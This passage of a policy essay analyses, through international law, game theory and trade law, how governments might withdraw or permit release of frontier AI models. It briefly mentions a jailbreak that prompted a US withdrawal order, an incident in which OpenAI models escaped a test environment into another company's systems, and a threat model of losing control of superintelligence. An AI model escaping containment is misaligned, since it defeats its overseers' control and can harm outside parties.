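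A broader order might pass one of these tests. Withdrawing every American model from a country with no tolerable substitute could leave its hospitals with too few worthwhile options, although Washington still would not have threatened the hospitals. Abizadeh accepts that pre-emptive methods other than physical force can sometimes be coercive, but does not say which. Remotely disabling a system that a hospital had bought and installed would more plausibly count as one than ending a subscription would.

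Lutnick's letter did name foreign persons, but a rule can name people without commanding them, just as a law against selling beer to children commands only shopkeepers. Anthropic's foreign researchers in the United States have a stronger case than users abroad, because the order stopped them from doing part of their jobs. So would someone in London who evaded such an order, if American prosecutors could charge her for it. But the order only withheld something from most foreigners.

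Christakis objected that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. Under Benvenisti's argument from equal worth, the government owes foreigners an explanation for that choice, and the limits of export law provide only part of that explanation.

### A minimal procedure for withdrawing a model

If American officials had accepted Benvenisti's duties, and nothing stronger, before June 2026, they would already have had a possible template for meeting them. Federal agencies must analyse the environmental consequences of many projects before going ahead, though they need not choose the greenest option. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* describes a hypothetical equivalent, an "international impact statement" for decisions with serious effects abroad.

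Officials would do most of the work before any emergency. They would publish the grounds on which they might withdraw a model, ask developers what kinds of foreign users depend on it for urgent work, and agree with other governments on whom to call at short notice.

Under this view, officials who received the report of the jailbreak would write a page or two before sending a letter to Anthropic. They would record what the jailbreak made possible that other available models did not, who abroad would lose access, and whether a narrower measure would be enough. The record should include a check like the one Anthropic later ran, in which it gave the same task to weaker models. A narrower measure may not have been available that Friday, because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality and had not yet trained the classifier that blocks the technique. If so, the officials would record that,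 and a temporary shutdown for everyone might still be the right decision.

Officials would then call the cybersecurity agencies of partner governments and Britain's AI Security Institute. Without describing the jailbreak, they would say that a withdrawal was coming and ask for any relevant evidence. Hospitals and other users could get notice at the moment of the shutdown, with advice on which models still worked.

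Urgency can excuse skipping the calls if people are likely to suffer serious harm during the delay, or if the warning itself would help attackers. If criminals are already using a jailbreak, officials should act at once and telephone the same evening. If only researchers at a friendly company are known to have it, a few hours of consultation adds much less risk, although someone else might find the flaw in the meantime. Sacks described a demonstration by a trusted partner, not an attack in progress. On that account, an afternoon of confidential calls before 12 June would have been reasonable, though a full public consultation would not.

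The excuse would only allow officials to act first. They would still owe partner governments an explanation within a few days, and would have to let foreign users describe their losses and ask for exemptions. They would answer in writing, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. They would also set an end date for the restriction, perhaps a week ahead, and would have to give reasons to renew it.

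The duty to accommodate foreigners when doing so imposes no burden would have had little effect on the first evening, because Anthropic could not separate one group of users from another. It became more relevant on 26 June, when Lutnick let listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again. By then the government had a working list, and adding Britain's AI Security Institute would have required only some vetting. Vetting is a small burden, but if that were enough to justify refusing, the duty could never apply. If a foreign hospital had shown that patients would die without the model, Benvenisti's exception for catastrophes might have required the United States to accept a larger burden.

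American officials would probably resist these requirements. The Opinio Juris essay predicts that the executive branch will dislike the extra paperwork, and notes that such requirements have rarely applied to foreign policy and defence. It adds that foreigners can already press their views in Washington through lobbyists, diplomats and campaign groups. Britain did this when it asked for an exemption. However, informal access favours those who already have connections, and in June it began to work only after the models were no longer available.

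Under the procedure, Lutnick could hear everyone and still keep both models off for the same eighteen days. Pettit would rightly object that the foreign hospital would depend on Lutnick's good will. But an official who must give written reasons, and knows that other governments will compare them with the next case, finds it harder to act on a grudge or a misread report.

A government deciding whether to permit an open-weight release would have less excuse to rush. It can seldom claim that waiting two weeks would be dangerous, and it cannot correct the decision later by consulting the people it overlooked. The 30 days of early access that Trump's executive order allows would be long enough to ask a foreign testing body how the release could harm that body's country.

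## The view that obligations come from agreements that benefit every party

Under Benvenisti's duties, American officials should consult a foreign testing body before a risky release even if they never promised to. People who trace obligations to agreements disagree, because they think officials often have excellent reasons to consult but wrong nobody by refusing if the two governments have no agreement. They also expect that when countries make separate decisions about frontier models, every country will fairly often end up worse off. They therefore want governments to sign agreements, and hold that a government that signs one must keep it.

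### Why consent binds

International law mostly works this way. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) describes consent as the main way in which states acquire legal obligations. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice wrote that restrictions on states' independence cannot be "presumed". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. Exceptions include customary law and UN Security Council decisions.

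The philosopher Thomas Christiano compares treaties to everyday promises. A person has no duty to meet someone for lunch until they promise to, and then they have one simply because they promised. He thinks a legitimate process of treaty-making creates duties in the same way. If the United States promised Britain two days' notice before withdrawing a model, it would owe two days even if one day would do just as well.

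Pavel cites the legal philosopher Samantha Besson, who argues that consent also gives small states a way to resist domination by large ones. Without it, the United States and China could write rules for AI between themselves and declare that Kenya had to follow them.

But consent cannot be the source of every obligation. States cannot make agreements binding by agreeing that they are, so there must already be a rule that agreements are binding. The view therefore needs at least one duty that nobody agreed to, the duty to keep agreements, and critics can ask why there should be only one. Besson herself denies, in *Law Beyond the State*, that consent makes international law valid or legitimate, though she thinks it may matter for other reasons.

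Pavel's main objection is that states are less secure when they can refuse or withdraw consent almost without limit. Canada, for example, had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it excluded disputes about certain fishing measures two days before adopting a law that let it board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters. An AI agreement that a government could leave two days before a dangerous release would give other countries very little protection. Defenders of consent can answer that states should negotiate long notice periods. Pavel thinks some rules must apply to every state whether it agrees or not, because a state's independence depends on other states respecting it.

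### What one country's choice costs another

The main reason to make agreements about AI is that governments tend not to count foreigners' losses. The numbers in the following examples are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

Suppose state A is deciding whether to allow the release of an open-weight model. A would gain 10 from new business and research but lose 4 to cyberattacks. State B would lose 9 to cyberattacks. A's officials see a net gain of 6 and allow the release, although the two countries together lose 3.

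A restriction can go wrong in the same way. Suppose withdrawing a different model would make A safer and leave it 1 better off after subtracting its companies' lost sales, while B's hospitals and firms would lose 5. A withdraws the model because it gains, and the two countries together lose 4.

| A's decision | Effect on A | Effect on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit the release | 10 − 4 = 6 | −9 | −3 |
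| Restrict the other model | 1 | −5 | −4 |

In both cases the two states could do better by making a deal. B would give up to 9 to prevent the release, and A would accept anything over 6. If B offers a trade concession worth 7.5, A gets 7.5 instead of 6, and B loses 7.5 instead of 9. B could offer anything between 1 and 5 to keep the other model available. Once A accepts an offer, it owes B what it promised. Until then, A has a reason to find out what B would offer, but no obligation to spare B the loss.

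Real governments would struggle to agree on the numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic and American officials disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was. Many people will also object that B should not have to pay A to avoid being attacked with A's model.

### Two producer states in a prisoner's dilemma

Sometimes both states create the danger. Suppose two producer states, A and B, each decide whether to restrict a dangerous kind of model or release it. Release here includes quietly giving the model to their own companies and agencies. The payoffs in this table are also invented, and the first number in each pair is A's and the second is B's.

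| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by restricting. So A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restricted. A promise alone does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking its promise.

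Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose the states face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each restricts until the other releases, and then releases every time. A state that cheats gains 1 in that round, getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3.

How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what one unit in the next round is worth to the state now. The later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

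2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means 2δ ≥ 1 − δ, and so δ ≥ 1/3.

A government can therefore keep the agreement out of self-interest if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This relative value, δ, also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. If officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that the next generation of models will give its owner a permanent lead and end the contest, δ is at most 0.3, which is less than a third, so the agreement fails.

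The calculation also assumes that each state notices cheating immediately. If detection takes one extra round, the cheating state gains 1 in each of two rounds before its losses begin, and δ has to be at least about 0.58. An open-weight release is public, but a secret transfer to an intelligence agency could go unnoticed for much longer.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) imagines two countries that agree to pause frontier development but could each secretly continue. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time and 1 if it does. With these numbers, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. The countries will pay for that monitoring only if neither country's cost exceeds its gain from cooperating.

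Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or almost 32 if the cost is halved. Gan's numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, but negotiators should expect to need stricter or cheaper inspection as a pause goes on.

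### When each state would restrict if it trusted the other

The states face a different problem if a state that releases alone gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because criminals also use the model against its own citizens.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A now prefers to restrict, because it gets 3 rather than 2. If B releases, A still prefers to release, because it gets 1 rather than 0. So there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone: both restrict, or both release. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both states prefer mutual restriction but neither wants to restrict alone.

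A's choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B restricting. Restricting gives A an average payoff of 3p, and releasing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restricting is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p is at least 1/2.

Verification therefore matters more than punishment in this game. A state that is sure the other is restricting has nothing to gain from cheating, so nobody needs to threaten it. If inspectors raised A's confidence that B was restricting from 40 to 60 per cent, that alone would lead A to restrict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would not change A's decision unless cheating also carried a penalty, such as the end of cooperation, because A would want to release even if it were certain that B was restricting.

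*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be an assurance game. Such a race could provoke an attack on data centres, and the winner could lose control of its system, or a few people could use it to seize power at home. The paper gives mutual restraint a value of 10. If 10 replaces the 3 in the table above, a one-in-nine chance that B will show restraint is enough for A to do the same, so the paper concludes that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. It accepts that inspections may reveal military secrets, and suggests keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI to reduce that risk.

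*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma and reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for disaster, and the conclusion follows only if governments care more about their relative position than about safety, as the paper assumes.

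*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement with an economic model of two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, much as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments want things other than profit.

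Officials' beliefs about the risk may matter as much as its real size. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests they may treat falling behind as certain and immediate but a disaster as uncertain and distant. Two governments in an assurance game could then act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in diplomacy, in which every major power supports "responsible AI" but the idea of a race leads them to postpone or weaken actual limits.

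Verification can also change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would make cheating less valuable because a cheat would find it harder to build a large lead. If good inspection reduced the payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma to less than 3, the states would be in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can conceal new capabilities for longer, because a cheat can get further ahead before its rival responds.

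### Companies that move, and the price of common rules

Governments also compete for companies. Companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still selling to customers in the stricter one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on a fair use defence against copyright claims, and also offered the service in Europe.

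Companies can encourage this competition by sharing their gains with the country that hosts them. Lancieri and his co-authors describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. A country that offered a frontier developer looser safety rules could similarly collect taxes from the developer while attackers used its models in other countries.

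But Lancieri and colleagues think it is fairly rare for companies to evade a law by moving, partly because governments can extend their rules to companies abroad. The EU's AI Act, for instance, can apply to a provider anywhere if its system affects the EU market. Evasion is also harder for companies that depend on large physical assets. This only partly applies to frontier developers, whose data centres are difficult to move but whose model weights are easy to copy.

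Competition can also make rules stricter. A company may follow the rules of its strictest large market everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, as Apple did when it adopted the EU's standard charging port for iPhones worldwide. Poorer countries often choose among existing models of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likens the European, Chinese and Indian models to products competing for buyers, and predicts that developing countries will choose more by the cost of adopting each model than by how well it protects people's rights.

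Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report* that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border harms, regulatory arbitrage, and gaps in governments' ability to regulate. Incompatible national standards can also divide markets and make safety measures less effective. But coordination limits sovereignty, leaves governments less room to experiment and to adapt rules to local conditions, and can require long negotiations between countries that want different things. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they leave open where countries should coordinate and in what form.

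In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual restriction gives each state 2 more than mutual release, so an agreement is worth signing only if inspections and lost flexibility take away less than 2 from each state. Delay also reduces the benefits. If negotiations take three years while developers produce a new generation of models every year, the states lose the benefits for three rounds and may end up with rules for models that nobody uses any more. States would probably do better with narrow agreements that they can update quickly than with a single code for all of AI.

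Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI rules will remain fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation among countries with similar interests. They think broad harmonisation would require something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity. Their framework is informal and draws largely on other industries, so the prediction is a reasoned guess. The G7's June 2026 discussions of access for trusted partners fit the prediction fairly well.

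### Countries with little to trade

In the first example, B could stop a release that would leave it 9 worse off by offering A something worth more than 6. A poor country facing the same danger might have nothing that A wants. A would have no reason to make an agreement with that country, and so would never have an obligation to it. The country's right to refuse consent would not protect it, because criminals could still use the released model against its hospitals.

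Contractarianism is the theory that moral rules get their force from agreements that serve each person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that each party has to contribute something or at least be able to disrupt cooperation. A familiar objection is that this leaves out severely disabled people, animals and the global poor. Those who take part may also get shares that reflect their power to hurt one another, which Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

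States can also make agreements that harm outsiders. Suppose states A and B repair their own computer systems and then agree to permit the release of a dangerous AI model. A and B each gain 3 units of benefit, but state C, which could not afford the repairs, loses 8. The agreement benefits both parties and imposes no legal duty on C, but it leaves the three states 2 units worse off in total.

A contractarian can reply that weak countries have more bargaining power than it seems. Several of them could bargain together over access to their markets, or a small country with cheap electricity could threaten to host developers who want to escape stricter rules elsewhere. But the second tactic rewards countries for threatening to undermine other countries' rules, and neither tactic helps a country that lacks both cheap electricity and customers.

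The philosopher David Gauthier gives a better reply. He limits what people may use in bargaining by borrowing John Locke's condition that nobody may improve their own position by making others worse off. If states accept this condition, A cannot demand payment from B for not releasing a dangerous model, because A was never entitled to impose the harm. To release the model fairly, A would have to compensate B with 9, which is more than the 6 A would gain, so A would not permit the release. A and B would similarly owe C 8 for a joint release that gains them only 6 in total.

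Gauthier's condition is less helpful to a country that wants access to a model. Declining to supply a model does not make B worse off, so B must still offer A something in return for access. Withdrawing a model that B already relies on is again harder to classify.

The condition also creates a problem for the theory, because if a state must not harm outsiders even before it has agreed to anything, then not every obligation comes from agreement. Gauthier answers that the condition is itself in everyone's interest, because people do not reliably keep bargains forced on them. That is a good reason for A to treat B fairly if B could later break the agreement, but a poor reason to be fair to C, which is not a party and cannot retaliate.

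Defenders of the view could accept a basic duty not to harm outsiders and leave everything else to negotiation, but they would still need to ensure that the negotiations were fair. Álvarez (2016) discusses Christiano's proposal for a "Fair Democratic Association" among states, which Christiano thinks is more feasible than making international institutions directly democratic. A fair process could stop rich countries from dictating terms to poor ones already taking part, but it would not give A a reason to invite C.

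## Whether existing international law already limits a state's choice

In the example of states A, B and C, no law stopped A and B from releasing a model that hurt C. Real states are less free because they owe one another some duties under customary law even without a treaty, and most have also joined trade agreements that restrict export bans. Governments and judges developed nearly all of these rules for things like smoke, mines, sugar and steel, so applying them to frontier models requires a lot of argument by analogy.

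### What a state may do when no rule forbids it

On 2 August 1926, the French steamship *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected that no rule of international law allowed the prosecution. In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), the majority of the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey needed no such permission because no rule forbade the prosecution.

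By the same reasoning, the United States may withdraw a model or allow its release unless someone can identify a rule against it. But *Lotus* is weak support for such a broad principle. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. States later reversed the result by treaty, so that only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after a collision at sea. Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval.

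The judges in *Lotus* also held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The June order stayed within this limit, because Lutnick gave instructions to a company in California and the effects abroad followed from what the company did at home. Sending American officials to London to unplug a computer would break it. Ordering a company to remotely disable a system that a foreign government has bought and installed falls between these two cases.

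A later case gives firmer support to a state that wants to withhold a model. In the 1980s the United States armed and funded the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. It also stopped aid to the country, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures were unlawful intervention in its affairs. The International Court of Justice (1986) ruled that supporting the contras was unlawful intervention but that the economic measures were not. It held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it chooses, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue.

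The Court's ruling allows more than the philosophers' principle of non-interference does. If the United States threatened to cut off the EU's access to American models unless the EU repealed the Digital Markets Act, a defender of that principle would object. But it is hard to see which customary rule the threat would break, since the United States had openly said it wanted to change the Nicaraguan government's policies, and the Court still found that its economic measures broke no such rule. The Court gave hardly any reasons on this point, though, and later judges might consider a threat to a country's hospitals more coercive than the loss of sugar sales.

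Nicaragua won part of its trade complaint against the United States because the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956. The treaty required a year's written notice to withdraw. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo, and twelve of the fifteen judges found a breach. The treaty exempted measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but the judges decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary. They saw no evidence that Nicaraguan policies, which Washington had criticised for four years, had become a threat in May 1985.

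The United States has similar treaties with Germany and Japan. Diplomats drafted them in the 1950s with ships and goods in mind, so they may not cover a German hospital's subscription to a hosted model. An ally's lawyers would still do well to read them before turning to customary law.

### The rule against harming other states

Customary law limits what a state may let people do on its territory. Early in the twentieth century, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible. According to a summary by the UN Environment Programme, they ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

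In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, Foster (2024) treats this duty as a general rule that protects other states' legal rights and interests, whatever kind of harm threatens them.

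The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that drafts treaties and puts customary law into writing, drafted detailed articles on hazardous activities based on the rule. Under these articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. States likely to suffer the harm have a right to take part in managing the risk, but not to veto the activity. The articles never became a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to a United Nations introduction to the subject. They count as evidence of customary law only where states and courts have accepted them.

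The Commission also limited the articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". It wanted to leave out the effects of monetary and economic policy, such as job losses in other countries when a central bank raises interest rates. The harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity and not from "an intervening policy decision". In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody will decide to use the weapons.

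In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the harm rule to climate change in an advisory opinion. The Court confirmed that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, even when the harm is global and many countries contribute to it. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but all fifteen judges adopted this one, and the law firm Freshfields' briefing *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States’ legal obligations* calls it an authoritative interpretation of the law.

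This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must use all the means reasonably available to it. It must make and enforce suitable rules, look for scientific evidence, assess risks beforehand, take precautions when the evidence is incomplete and, where necessary, notify and consult other states. The Court expects more from a state with more money and expertise. It also found a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. States can meet this duty without signing treaties, but they must make a good-faith effort to act together.

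All of this concerns environmental harm, which does not include a cyberattack on a hospital. A lawyer could argue that the opinion extends to AI because the Court traces the environmental duty back to the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned naval mines. The argument is respectable, but no international court has accepted it for software.

### Letting a dangerous model go

Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a new model. Government testers find that the model can guide an unskilled person through breaking into the software that runs hospital scanners, but officials let the company publish it. Four months later, criminals in a third country use a downloaded copy to shut down the scanners in a dozen British hospitals, and Britain accuses the United States of breaking the harm rule.

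Britain could easily prove that the other government knew of the danger, because that government's own testers had reported it. Britain could probably prove this even without the report, as the judges in *Corfu Channel* inferred what Albania knew from how closely it watched its coast. A government also cannot protect itself by refusing to test. The Commission defines risk by what a properly informed observer saw or should have seen, and it expects states to look for dangerous activities. Trump's executive order lets American agencies examine models before release if the developer agrees. Agencies that do so will find it harder to claim that they did not know of a danger.

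This kind of attack was foreseeable, though nobody could have predicted the date or which hospitals would be hit. Britain would have more difficulty making its case if the model had acquired the ability only after a stranger retrained it, because under the Commission's articles a state is generally not answerable for consequences that nobody could foresee. But people routinely retrain open-weight models and strip out their safeguards, so a government can foresee that somebody will.

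A dozen hospitals without scanners would be serious harm by most definitions, and the Commission requires only "significant" harm, which is more than detectable and has a real effect on something like health, industry or property. It also considers probability and size together, so a small chance of a disaster can be enough. A slight rise in fraudulent emails would be much less likely to qualify, even if the worldwide cost were large.

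Causation is harder, but how much it matters depends on what Britain wants. Under the Court's climate opinion, Britain does not have to prove that the release caused damage to get a declaration that the United States broke its duty, or an order to comply in future. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the law professor Jutta Brunnée calls this a crucial clarification, because some earlier judgments had suggested that a state that neglected its precautions broke the rule only if harm followed.

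To get compensation, Britain must show what the Court calls a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the damage. Investigators would have to find out which model the criminals used, and the developer has no records of how a downloaded copy is used. The United States could then reply that several other models would have worked equally well, much as Anthropic argued that the June jailbreak exposed nothing new. Other causes do not by themselves excuse a state, but they would make the damages very hard to calculate.

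American lawyers would also argue that the criminals caused the harm by choosing to attack. The Commission's stockpile example supports this argument, because stockpiled weapons harm victims only after people decide to use them. An accident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, would fit the articles better, since nobody decided to attack. Even then, someone would still have to argue that the effects of running software are "physical".

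An older case helps Britain more, although Britain lost it. In 1862 the British government failed to stop a shipyard near Liverpool from completing a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. Confederate officers then used the ship to attack American merchant vessels far from Britain. Although a private company had built the ship and the Confederates had chosen to use it, an arbitral tribunal in 1872 held Britain responsible for failing to exercise due diligence.

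Britain had argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that care should be in proportion to the danger and the strength of the government concerned. The Commission notes that the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition, which would now require a lot of care from the American government. But the two countries had agreed beforehand on the rules the tribunal would apply, and those rules concerned neutral states in wartime, so the case is an analogy rather than a precedent.

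*Corfu Channel* is also hard to apply because it bars a state from letting people use its *territory* to violate other states' rights. The criminals ran their copy in a third country and did nothing on American soil. If they had used a hosted model instead, every request would have gone through the provider's servers, perhaps in Virginia, and the rule would apply more naturally. Britain would do better to rely on *Trail Smelter* and argue that the company published the model in the United States and thereby caused damage elsewhere, as the smelter did by releasing smoke that crossed the border.

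The case would probably depend on whether the United States had taken reasonable care, most of which has to come before the weights are published. The Court explained in the climate opinion that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies, so the United States could not avoid responsibility by saying that a company had published the weights. It might win if officials had weighed the test results, delayed publication until the scanners' manufacturer had repaired the software, and warned foreign cybersecurity agencies. It would probably lose if they had ignored the report.

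Britain would therefore have an arguable case that the United States broke the law, and a poor case for money.

### Withholding a useful model

Suppose instead that officials forbid the company to offer a useful model abroad, knowing that British hospitals will diagnose some cancers later as a result. For the patients, this is as serious as a cyberattack, but Britain's legal case is much weaker because nothing harmful has left the United States. The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* required Canada to control the smelter's fumes, but not to supply American farmers with metal.

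The Commission's limit to physical consequences is also a stronger objection when a government withholds a model, because the harm then comes entirely from a policy decision, which is what the Commission wanted to exclude. When criminals misuse a released model, one can at least debate whether their choice breaks the link between the release and the harm. The Court's statement in the Nicaragua case supports the same objection.

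The law might treat a sudden withdrawal differently if it physically injured someone. For example, a hospital might be using a model to guide a surgical machine when the service stops. The harm would be immediate and foreseeable, and a few hours' notice might have prevented it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that due diligence required that notice, but not that it required the United States to keep the model running.

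Foster suggests another possible limit. International courts have sometimes held that a state must exercise its sovereignty in good faith and avoid "manifestly excessive" harm to the rights and interests of others. One of her examples is a 2009 judgment about the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua could regulate boats on the river, but not in a way that excessively burdened Costa Rica's right to navigate it, which came from an 1858 treaty. Britain has no similar right to American models, so it could rely on this principle only after negotiating one.

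### Export bans in trade law

Nearly all trading countries, including the United States and China, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article XI of the WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, members may tax exports but generally may not ban or restrict them through quotas, licences or other measures.

Chips are goods, so this rule applies to them. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken Article XI by supervising chip exports to stop companies from selling below cost, and by taking up to three months to issue licences. American controls on advanced chips go much further, and almost certainly break the rule unless an exception covers them.

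China made this argument in December 2022, when it opened case DS615 by asking the United States for consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists China's claims under Article XI and under the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the complaint concerned measures under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick later used against Anthropic.

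Trade law is harder to apply to a hosted model. When a British doctor sends a question to a server in America and gets an answer, the exchange looks like a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) mostly governs how a country treats foreign companies that want to sell to its people, and it has no counterpart to Article XI of the GATT. The United States might therefore have a complaint if Britain shut an American model out of its market, but Britain probably has none if the United States stops an American company from serving British customers.

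China also relies on Article VI of GATS. Where a member has promised to open a sector to foreign suppliers, it must administer "measures of general application" affecting that trade in a reasonable, objective and impartial way. Lutnick's letter would be hard to defend under that standard, since he explained neither his reasons nor his criteria. But he wrote privately to one company, so a panel might decide that the letter was not a measure of general application.

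Model weights carried across a border on a disk are a good. WTO members have never agreed whether downloaded weights are a good or a service, so it is unclear which of the two agreements covers them. Trade law therefore protects buyers of chips best and users of hosted models least, although far more people depend directly on the models than on the chips.

### How far judges can examine a claim of national security

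The security exception in Article XXI of GATT may make even a clear breach of Article XI lawful. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in arms, supplies for a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a very similar exception. The 1956 treaty with Nicaragua lacked the words "it considers", which is partly why the judges in that case decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary.

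The United States has long argued that only the member invoking the security exception can judge whether it applies. When Nicaragua took the 1985 US embargo to GATT as well, the panel's specially drafted instructions kept it from judging the American security claim. The panel's report, GATT (1986), records the American representative saying that these instructions had been written for that dispute alone.

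A panel first ruled on the exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Central Asia, and argued that the panel could not examine its reasons. The panel disagreed, and held that a panel decides objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. The member chooses which security interests to protect, but must do so in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection with those interests. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the member has to explain what those interests are. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

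In December 2022 panels applied the same approach to the United States and ruled against it. In four cases they rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel found that tension between the United States and China over Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The United States rejected the rulings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body had had too few members to hear cases since 2019, because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the appeals left the rulings without legal force.

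Under these rulings, the United States could probably defend a ban on selling advanced chips to the Chinese army. It would have more trouble defending an order like Lutnick's, if trade law applied to one. He cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and it is hard to see a plausible connection between that risk and a hospital in Britain. The government might reply that nobody could have cut off those services in time without also cutting off users like the hospital. That argument concerns what was practical that weekend and would not justify keeping the restriction for long.

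No panel has applied any of this to chips or models. USTR still lists DS615 as pending, with no entries after February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR reserved its position that national security is not open to review under WTO rules. If China asked for a panel and won, the United States could appeal that ruling too, and the ruling would have no legal force while the Appellate Body could not sit.

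### Whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace

States disagree about whether a government that breaks into computers in another country violates a rule of sovereignty, or whether sovereignty is only a background principle from which narrower rules follow. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, sorts governments into three groups in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another is unlawful, even if it does no damage. Most Western states accept a rule of sovereignty but think a state breaks it only by causing physical damage, making a system stop working or interfering with government functions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of experts and sponsored by NATO's cyber defence centre, sets out that view. The United States and Britain want more freedom. In 2021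 the United States said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but did not say whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

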